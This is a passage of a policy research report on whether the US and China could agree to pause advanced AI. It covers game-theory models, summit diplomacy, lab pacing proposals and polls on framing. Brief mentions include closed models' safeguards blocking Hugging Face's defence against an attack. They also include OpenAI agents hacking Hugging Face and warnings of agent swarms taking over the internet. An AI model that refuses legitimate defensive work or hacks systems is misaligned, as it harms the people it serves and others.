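Gan uses a separate game, with payoffs chosen for illustration, to ask whether the countries would keep to a pause. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond, and the rival gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but each country is 1.5 better off if both pause than if both race, and they can spend some of that gain on monitoring.

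If inspectors catch a cheating country in time, the other country restarts its programme and the cheating country gets a payoff of 1.0. A 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating, because it lowers the average payoff from cheating to about 2.5, the same as for complying.

Maintaining that chance requires more monitoring as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. Inspectors then have less time to notice and need to search more intensively. After subtracting the burden of monitoring, each country gets 1.64 at the start and 1.30 after a year. After two years it gets 0.70, which is less than the 1.0 it would get from a race.

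With these payoffs, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, which is shorter than the two-year pause that cut the risk to 7%. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If both countries also committed to the same level of safety research, and inspectors could verify it, the limit would be 25.5 months. Cheaper inspections and shared safety work could therefore make the promised gain last, which a better description of the agreement can't do.

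Aarne and Petrie also treat fast detection as a condition of mutual gain. They study AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove how someone has used the chip. In their model, keeping an agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth more, and both losing and catastrophe are worth nothing. Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If a cheater could build a large secret lead and win 90% of the time, cheating would be worth about 1.2. If quick detection reduced the cheater's chance of winning to 50%, cheating would be worth only about 0.7.

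Faster inspections can therefore turn an agreement from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to human rivals than to an uncontrolled AI, which makes cheating more tempting than their model implies.

Greater fear of a race doesn't always make an agreement more stable. When Gan used the 80% risk from the simulation in the game, the leader preferred to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating, because restarting was too dangerous. The leader's threat to restart was therefore not believable, and no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. Safety research eventually made a race survivable and the threat believable, but at the original monitoring cost the agreement was sustainable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A campaign that persuaded both governments that a race would be a disaster could therefore also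 lead one of them to expect no response if it cheated.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a state would pause its development of superintelligence purely out of self-interest. In their model, a state that races and wins faces a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses avoids that risk and may still win later, but it is less likely to win if its rival races.

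The main variable is how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and a small lead is usually enough to win. By the paper's formulas, racing is then the only stable outcome if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, so the states need to trust each other in order to pause. Above 8.9 times, each state would pause whatever the other did.

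Reducing the winner's advantage also makes a pause easier. If the loser still got 30% of the value of winning, a joint pause would be stable at about 0.8 times instead of 1.6. An agreement could do this by requiring the winner to share the benefits of superintelligence, as long as the loser believed the winner would comply.

Roussel and colleagues suggest that states are moving towards these conditions. They cite warnings from experts, opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, and the spread of government AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has risen, but not how much computing power or influence any government would give up. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

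The model also leaves out much that matters to an agreement, as the researchers acknowledge. There are only two states, each chooses only once, and neither has elections or competing factions. The game also ends when one state succeeds, an assumption similar to the one that made such a difference in Gan's simulation.

### The relative-gains objection

The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that a state may reject an agreement that benefits it if its rival benefits more. No world government protects states from each other, so a partner that grows stronger could later become a threat. In Grieco's formula, an agreement's value to a state is the state's own payoff minus its rival's lead, with the lead multiplied by a number that represents how much the state worries about it.

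In the two-state example, suppose this number is 1. Equal restraint is still worth 50, because neither state is ahead. But a state that races alone and avoids catastrophe now values the outcome at 140 instead of 80, because it also values its lead of 60. The risk of catastrophe at which racing alone stops being better than equal restraint therefore rises from 37.5% to about 64%.

A state that is behind may also reject an agreement that preserves its rival's lead, even if both would gain from it. Suppose joint restraint gives the leader 60 and the follower 40, while a race gives each 50 if there is no catastrophe and 0 if there is. A follower that cared only about its own payoff would prefer the agreement if it believed the risk of catastrophe was above 20%. A follower that subtracted the leader's 20-point advantage from its own payoff would value the agreement at 20, and would prefer it only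 if the risk was above 60%. If it believed the risk was between 20% and 60%, telling it that both sides gain would be accurate but would not address its objection to the gap.

Two replies appeared in 1991. Robert Powell argued, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, that a rival's larger gain matters when the rival could use it to attack successfully. If war would do the attacker more harm than good, states can cooperate even when the gains are uneven. Duncan Snidal argued, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, that uneven gains hinder cooperation most between two states and that the problem shrinks quickly as more states join, because a state that refuses a good deal with one rival may fall behind all the others.

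Snidal's reply is only partly reassuring about AI, because the United States and China are so far ahead of other countries. Powell's reply depends on whether a lead in AI would make war winnable, and Rendall and colleagues describe a dispute over this. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would weaken a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to prevent this, and others think spies would soon erase any lead.

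Relative gains also matter less if the main danger is losing control of AI, because a lead is worthless after a catastrophe that destroys both states. A government that fears losing control therefore has more reason to accept an uneven agreement than a government that mainly fears its rival.

### Different stakes for leaders and followers

Finke assumes that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but it isn't obvious which side would be harder to persuade to accept limits. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state with a 95% chance of winning if both sides race or both pause would pause even if its rival raced. Racing would be the rival's best chance of overtaking, so it would join the pause only if it thought a catastrophe was at least 3.9 times as bad as winning was good.

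Aarne and Petrie worry more about the leader. If winning is worth 1.5 and the leader has an 80% chance of winning, it will join only if it believes the risk of catastrophe exceeds about 17%. They suggest that the follower could offer concessions to make joining more attractive.

The models reach different conclusions because they rest on different assumptions about what happens to the lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader can pause and still expect to win later, whereas in Aarne and Petrie's, it gives up its chance of dominance in return for keeping the current balance of power. The same clause could therefore be a gain for one country and a sacrifice for the other. A promise to preserve the lead would reassure the leader, but its rival would take it to mean that it must stay behind.

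In Gan's game, giving the leader a better position in a future race makes an agreement more fragile. If the leader would win 55% of control over AI's future instead of 50%, the limit falls from 18.9 months to 10.8 because the follower has less to gain from cooperating. But a smaller gap in computing power also shortens the agreement, since the countries have less time to respond to cheating.

### An experiment on falling behind

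In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play an online game in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player ahead at the end won 100 points. But winners, including players who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe choices they had made, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

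In the two riskier versions, both players could gain a lot from restraint. If both chose safety for nine rounds, each would earn 59 points. If both always chose the unsafe option, each would average about 27 points with a maximum risk of 60%, and about 7 with a maximum of 90%. Players still chose the unsafe option often. One reason may be that a player could gain a lot by cheating a little. With a 60% maximum, a player who made one unsafe choice against a rival who always played safe would win the race with less than a 7% chance of a setback.

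The results supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Players made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured before the game, didn't predict their choices.

Players were also more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so. For a player who was level with her rival and had played safe in the previous round, the rival's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds of her choosing it too. Players made more unsafe choices when they were behind, but this effect was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

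These patterns fit the idea that people hold back only if their rivals do, but they don't prove that a rival's move caused the response, because each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race. Players also couldn't make agreements, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, unlike a catastrophe that both would share. The researchers varied only the maximum risk, not the wording, so the experiment can't show whether describing safety as a mutual gain would have made players more careful.

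## How have AI limits been presented to governments and companies, and how did they respond?

Governments have readily agreed that AI poses shared risks and offers shared benefits when they had to commit to little. They have objected mainly to terms that would slow their own companies or keep them behind a rival. None of these episodes was a controlled test of framing, because each new message came with new terms, a new host or a new government, which could also explain the response.

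### From safety to impact

In November 2023, Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the first in a series of international AI summits. In the summit's declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration began with AI's benefits but mainly framed the issue as avoiding losses. The United States and China both signed, promising to identify risks together and keep talking, but neither had to limit anything.

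Later hosts changed the summit's name and its message.

| Summit | Main message | Who signed | What they promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (Bletchley Park, 2023) | Powerful AI could do catastrophic harm | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | To study the risks together |
| Seoul, 2024 | AI should be safe, innovative and inclusive | Leaders' declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU. China signed neither | To work towards shared risk thresholds |
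| Action (Paris, 2025) | AI should be open, inclusive and sustainable | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the US or UK | To widen access and cooperate on governance |
| Impact (New Delhi, 2026) | AI's benefits should reach everyone | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trustworthy AI |

Companies came closer than governments to accepting a limit. In Seoul, 16 of them, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. But each company chose its own threshold, and nobody could penalise a company for ignoring it. A company with a strict threshold also risked losing customers to a company with a looser one. The companies had agreed to publish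 their plans before the Paris summit, but some missed the deadline.

In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The French hosts also stressed opportunity, but the United States refused to sign the joint statement. Britain refused too, because its government thought the statement was too vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

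The more positive message in Paris was not enough to win signatures from the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both signed at Bletchley. The most obvious explanation for the American refusal is that President Trump had taken office three weeks earlier. His administration might have rejected the same text whatever the summit was called.

Both countries signed in New Delhi, but the promises there were voluntary and mostly about spreading AI rather than restraining it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The American signature is therefore poor evidence that a positive message would persuade the United States to accept limits.

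The Seoul leaders' declaration had the fewest signatories, and the ministers who met there took on the most specific task. This resembles the trade-off in climate treaties, where more demanding commitments tend to attract fewer countries, but the Seoul organisers had also invited fewer leaders.

### Research that rivals can share

Some researchers have looked for topics on which rivals would gain from working together. More than 100 of them, including people from American and Chinese institutions, met in Singapore in April 2025. The resulting report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, calls such topics areas of mutual interest. Aircraft makers, for example, compete for sales but cooperate on safety standards. AI developers could similarly share ways to test models for dangerous abilities, or to verify that another developer is keeping its promises, without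 giving up much competitive advantage.

The mutual-gain frame fits these terms well because each party gives the others something useful and nobody has to slow down. But because nobody has to slow down, the consensus is weak evidence about limits. The researchers also couldn't commit their governments or employers, and people who attend a conference on safety cooperation probably favour it already. Better verification would still make cheating on a future pause easier to detect. In the payoff models, that can decide whether a pause is worth joining.

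### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, but the talks didn't become regular. In 2026, AI was a topic at three meetings between President Trump and China's President Xi.

| Meeting | Result on AI | What remained unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The leaders discussed an official dialogue | They did not formalise it |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | Which incidents to report, and what happens after a report |
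| Shenzhen, November | According to American officials, "minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | What "minimum" means, and how anyone would check |

Fudan University (2026) judged that the May meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. But when news of a planned dialogue emerged in July, Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). This suspicion resembles reactive devaluation, but the Chinese government still took part.

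US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent then announced that the dialogue had been set up and that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. Six days later, both governments said they had agreed on a channel for AI incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

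Bessent mostly presented the US-China AI dialogue as a way to avoid losses. In a speech on 10 November, he said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But he said the countries would keep competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

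Players in public goods games matched each other's giving more readily than each other's restraint. This may be why the two governments began by sharing information, though the channel also requires them to give up much less than a pause would. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel doesn't require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, expected it to do little to reduce competition.

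Setting up a channel also doesn't ensure anyone will use it. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, the governments still hadn't publicly explained who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

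Some Chinese commentators wanted firmer terms. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the countries should first agree on what counts as a major risk, then on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a country fails to report. These rules would make the channel more useful but also riskier to join, because a country that reported a serious failure might expose a weakness to its rival or invite demands for stricter controls.

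### Racing and mutual benefit

Trump, meanwhile, described AI as a race. He claimed that regulating it could let China overtake the United States and repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins" (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). On the morning of his September summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that the US government was proposing an incident channel in private while rejecting guardrails in public.

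If framing affects cooperation by changing expectations, such mixed messages should make agreement less likely, yet the two governments still agreed on a channel. Perhaps Chinese officials gave more weight to what Bessent offered in the talks than to Trump's posts. Or perhaps the mixed messages did no harm because the channel required so little trust. A pause on training would require more, so it would be a harder test of whether governments can agree despite mixed messages.

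The White House said in September that the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But in November, China's state news agency still reported Xi using the old term. There is no evidence that the new name changed what either government was willing to do. Its effect could go either way, since "super intelligence" might remind people of a technology that nobody can control, or of a prize worth winning.

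Chinese official statements are more favorable to the idea of mutual gain, though not necessarily to limits on AI. When China's commerce ministry announced the first AI discussion within the trade talks, it said the two trade teams had followed the principle of "win-win cooperation" (CCTV News, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话；第八轮经贸磋商达成了多项共识*). The specific issues it listed under that principle were about trade, including tariffs. In the official Chinese account of the November meeting, Xi similarly called for mutual benefit in trade, while on AI he spoke of guarding against security risks (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*).

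Commentary in Chinese state media went further. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) urges the two countries to abandon zero-sum thinking about AI so that both can benefit. But it presents technology barriers as the main obstacle, arguing that they raise the cost of innovation and leave less room for cooperation. The mutual gain would come partly from removing restrictions, which is almost the opposite of what advocates of a pause want.

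Zhang (2026), in *中美AI合作有何新空间*, argues more modestly that it is unrealistic to ask China and the US to stop competing over advanced chips and frontier models. He proposes that they keep strict limits on exchanges in sensitive areas, such as military AI, and list other areas for cooperation, including safety testing and crisis communication. Zhang describes a security dilemma, in which one side speeds up because it fears the other's lead and the other responds in kind. He concludes that the countries need institutions to manage their competition.

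If a minister proposed a halt as "win-win", her Chinese counterpart might therefore agree with the phrase but ask for chips, because the two governments would have different agreements in mind. Each agreement would offer a real gain.

### What happened in November

The US and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but hadn't defined them (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations that sought to control the technology.

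Bessent was more specific about the result. He told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then spoke more narrowly of "major" military actions. The official Chinese account doesn't mention military decisions. It reports only that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control.

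These accounts are compatible, but they leave a lot of room for disagreement about what counts as human involvement. A commander is involved in a military decision whether she approves a list of targets chosen by AI or chooses every target herself. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If the new understanding extends this to other military operations, it could matter a great deal, though neither government has announced a way to check whether the other complies.

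It is less clear whether the AI dialogue held the separate round planned for November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the leaders did discuss AI there. But five days later, the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for November and mentioned no results. The agreed exchange of testing methods may have begun privately. By then, the governments had announced a conversation between leaders, but no text or agreed definition of a dangerous incident.

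In his commentary, Gilad Abiri calls the incident channel a good first step, but notes that it only helps after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments to next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. That would bring the talks much closer to limits on AI, and he thinks American policy is an obstacle.

Bessent tried to separate cooperation on AI from competition. He said that human involvement in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview argued that American labs needed to stay ahead. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies could rent in data centres abroad. If the Chinese government had judged the whole relationship by relative gains, it might have refused to discuss AI that week.

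China had other possible reasons to talk. Xi wanted looser chip controls, and both leaders wanted to preserve a trade truce that was due to expire in January. Talking about AI was an easy way to support these aims. Both governments may also have become more worried after July, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) warned that the chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal could still strain relations. Bessent's talk of shared risks coincided with the incident, the summit and the trade bargaining, so the effect of his framing can't be separated from theirs.

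### A slowdown with chip controls

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for a slowdown in an essay published on 12 September 2026. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He wrote that setting a global pace would require cooperation with China. His essay presented the slowdown as a way for everyone who uses the internet to avoid a loss.

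According to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026), Amodei also wrote that the United States and other countries would be in serious danger if China took the lead in AI. He asked the American government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also called for a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China.

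The two parts of the proposal fit together from an American point of view. In Gan's model, a country can pause because it is ahead, so a larger lead would allow more time for safety research. Anyone who thinks that China would use advanced AI more dangerously than the United States also has a reason to slow both countries while keeping China behind. For China, however, the American lead is the threat, because China would have to slow its development in return for avoiding a catastrophe and would have fewer chips to help it catch up if the agreement failed.

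Beijing reacted within two days. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve no one's interest. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that the United States was leading.

The Chinese criticism was largely about the chip restrictions, which would have harmed China however gently Amodei had described them, so it doesn't show that the frightening message backfired. Beijing rejected Amodei's package but not the idea of a shared risk. Guo also said that all parties should work together on AI, and less than a week later He Lifeng discussed AI with Bessent.

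Other circumstances may have made the reaction harsher. Anthropic restricts access to its models in China, so its chief executive was unlikely to persuade Beijing. Four days before the essay appeared, three American agencies had accused six Chinese firms of copying the abilities of American models, which China denied. With the September summit approaching, an attack on chip controls would also have been useful to Beijing, which hoped to have them loosened. Trump's response has a simple explanation too, since he had opposed stricter regulation before Amodei wrote the essay.

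In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for American rules modelled on aviation safety. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei acknowledged that regulation can reduce a technology's benefits, but compared AI to planes and medicines, which most people already expect someone to test. Such a law would bind companies, unlike a call for global pacing, which binds nobody until governments agree on terms.

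On 23 September, Amodei told the UN Security Council that no leader, company or nation could manage AI alone. He suggested starting with commitments every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's promises and, eventually, a global alert system. This was closer to a mutual-gain proposal than the essay was, because most governments would give up very little in the first step.

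Even this drew suspicion at the same meeting, where Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American chip controls and of rules that would favour a few companies. The United States and China announced their incident channel three days later, but Amodei's speech can't have been the cause, because Bessent had proposed the channel before Amodei spoke. A real test would present the same pacing proposal to similar officials with and without the chip restrictions, and vary the warning about danger separately.

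### What companies have offered each other

AI companies face a dilemma similar to that of states, since a company that delays a model may lose customers and staff to a competitor that doesn't. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI labs signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. This shows that concern about pace was widespread inside the labs, but employees can't commit their employers to anything. The Hugging Face attack happened the same month, which makes it harder to tell how much of the later interest in pacing came from the statement.

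OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council in September that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Roytburg notes that this undercuts the usual claim that companies are trapped in a race. Altman's statement also makes a slowdown sound like ordinary good management rather than a sacrifice. But a company that slows down by choice can also decide when to end the slowdown, and one that slows for a few weeks to fix a faulty model may not have given up any lead.

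On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more ambitious proposal. Labs would agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and go past each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Altman and Brockman openly accepted a possible sacrifice, saying they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The benefit they offered in return was avoiding a harm.

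The limits would need a measure of ability that every lab accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. A shared limit could set a perplexity that no model may go below until its developer has met the safety conditions.

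The proposal goes further than the Seoul commitments, in which each company chose its own threshold. With a common limit, a lab that holds back could expect its competitors to hold back at the same point, so it would have less to lose by cooperating. But the proposal doesn't bind OpenAI or anyone else. Labs would still have to agree on where to set the limit, decide who judges the safeguards and find a way to catch a lab that trains a better model in secret.

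Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and offered to work with others. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting it would push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting text, so a lab could stay within the limit while building a more dangerous system.

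Kaplan objects to the terms of the proposed limit, so better wording wouldn't answer his objections. If he is right, the limit would burden labs that relied on better text prediction without preventing the harm it was meant to prevent. Anthropic still cooperated in a small way by publishing the figures, which other labs can now compare with their own. This was a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model would be.

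The companies may also have self-interested reasons to discuss limits. A shared limit could stop competitors from overtaking the leading labs. Roytburg points out that rich companies could most easily afford the testing and verification that Amodei and Altman favour. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. He had a commercial interest in saying so, because his company distributes open models. But his team had also recently tried to use closed American models to defend against the July attack, and the models' safeguards blocked them. The team turned to an open Chinese model instead.

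An agreement could therefore benefit every lab that signs it but leave smaller developers worse off. If the signatories called it a mutual gain, those developers would have good reason to question whether that included them.

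## Does wording change public support for limits on AI?

Few experiments have tested whether wording changes public support for limits on AI, and most of the effects they found were small or uncertain. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read the same AI treaty described as either a mutual gain or a sacrifice. Majorities support AI safety rules in polls with many wordings, but these polls are mostly about domestic rules, which a country can adopt without trusting a rival.

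### Four messages about an arms race

In the closest randomised test, Zhang and Dafoe (2019, *Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. All of them read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. About a quarter read nothing more, and the rest also read one of three messages.

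The nationalist message argued for much more investment in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a leaked memo comparing China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. The war-risks message warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they couldn't control, and quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war. The common-humanity message repeated this warning word for word, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking's statement that AI could be a disaster for civilisation but that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

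Participants then responded to two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

| Message | People | Invest more in military AI: agree / disagree | Cooperate with China: agree / disagree |
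|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49% / 14% | 49% / 16% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% / 17% | 46% / 19% |
| War risks | 493 | 46% / 20% | 50% / 16% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% / 13% | 51% / 15% |

Only the war-risks message had a clear effect, reducing support for military investment. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on this experiment, reports that agreement fell by 27%, but that can't refer to the share of people who agreed, which fell by only 3 points. The average answer fell by about 0.2 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

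Even this effect could be due to chance. The experiment tested three messages on two statements, which makes six comparisons. If none of the messages had any effect, there would still be roughly a one in four chance that at least one comparison looked statistically significant. The experiment could also have missed real effects. With about 500 people per group, it could reliably detect only changes of around 9 percentage points or more in the share agreeing, although comparing average answers is somewhat more sensitive. Even the successful climate messages that Voelkel and colleagues tested had much smaller effects.

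The experiment can't show whether Hawking's hopeful ending cancelled out the warning, because the two messages also had different speakers and only Musk mentioned a world war.

The war-risks message reduced support for military investment but did not clearly increase support for cooperation. Answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so many people apparently saw no conflict between arming against China and cooperating with it. Zhang and Dafoe suggested testing messages that explain how military investment could make cooperation less likely.

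Everyone in the experiment judged the same statement about cooperation, which mentioned both the danger avoided and the advantages given up, so the experiment doesn't compare presenting cooperation as a gain with presenting it as a sacrifice. Even the people who saw no further message had read about a race, so the experiment also can't show what would happen if politicians stopped talking about one.

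Later experiments have mostly tested descriptions of AI itself rather than of an agreement. The exceptions include two pilot studies, with 39 and 40 Americans, that tried to increase support for international cooperation on AI. One led people to consider whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligence, and the other had them imagine a military crisis with China. Neither clearly changed attitudes, but experiments this small could have detected only a very large effect.

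### Eight questions about oversight

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters in the United States. The institute, which advocates AI safety policies, asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute presents this as evidence that support persists when the wording changes.

But the questions also described different policies. The 78% chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation, while the 59% supported national-security testing of the most capable models. Two questions about checks before release came closest to describing one policy in different words. Support was 71% for "mandatory pre-release safety testing" and 65% for "a formal pre-release review process". The 6-point gap might come from the word "safety", but people could reasonably prefer a mandatory test to a review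 that might be a formality. The institute also didn't randomly assign the questions to different people.

The survey gives clearer evidence that support for a limit depends on the alternative. One option was to ban AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Advocates and opponents of a ban could each truthfully cite one of these results as evidence that the public agrees with them.

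International coordination had less support, with 55% in favour and 26% against. In its summary of results by party, the institute describes this item as coordinating with allies on standards, so the result gives little evidence about whether voters would accept a deal with China.

Voters might also change their minds after hearing the other side. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey in which 1,202 Americans read arguments for and against several policies. One policy was a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire on targets without human control, with an international agency to enforce it.

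Between 60% and 64% of participants found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that restraint could give America's enemies the upper hand. The arguments in favour convinced 74% to 81%, and 74% ended up supporting the treaty. This result is more encouraging than that of the nuclear ban experiment, in which criticism sharply reduced support, but people in this survey also heard arguments in favour. The survey also had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the criticism reduced support.

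### The lead over China

Describing AI development as a race with China might reduce support for limits if voters care a lot about winning. Polls give very different impressions of how much they care. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of 3,488 adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 adults rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10.

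Much of this gap probably comes from how the pollsters grouped the answers. Another 34% of Pew's respondents called leading somewhat important, which brings the total to 77%. In RAND's survey, only 37% gave leadership the top score of 10. Both surveys suggest that most Americans want the US to lead but that many don't regard it as vital.

When pollsters ask people to choose between leading in AI and safety, most choose safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if this might mean giving up the lead to China. A year earlier, the firm found similar support for rules that made American companies less competitive, though a majority also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress.

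Polls for groups with a stake in AI policy found similar results. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that a poll for a coalition of creative organisations found more support for AI guardrails than for the view that leading China in technology is important. An earlier AI Policy Institute poll, which TIME reported, found most voters sceptical of racing China without regulation.

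If voters would accept stricter rules that bound only their own country, they might be even more willing to accept a halt that also bound China. But they may have imagined fairly mild rules. And as in the climate polls, their answers had no consequences for them.

Telling voters that a halt would preserve the American lead might not reassure them, because many Americans don't think the United States is ahead. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% saw the two as about equal, and 33% were unsure. To people who think China is ahead, preserving the current balance would mean staying behind.

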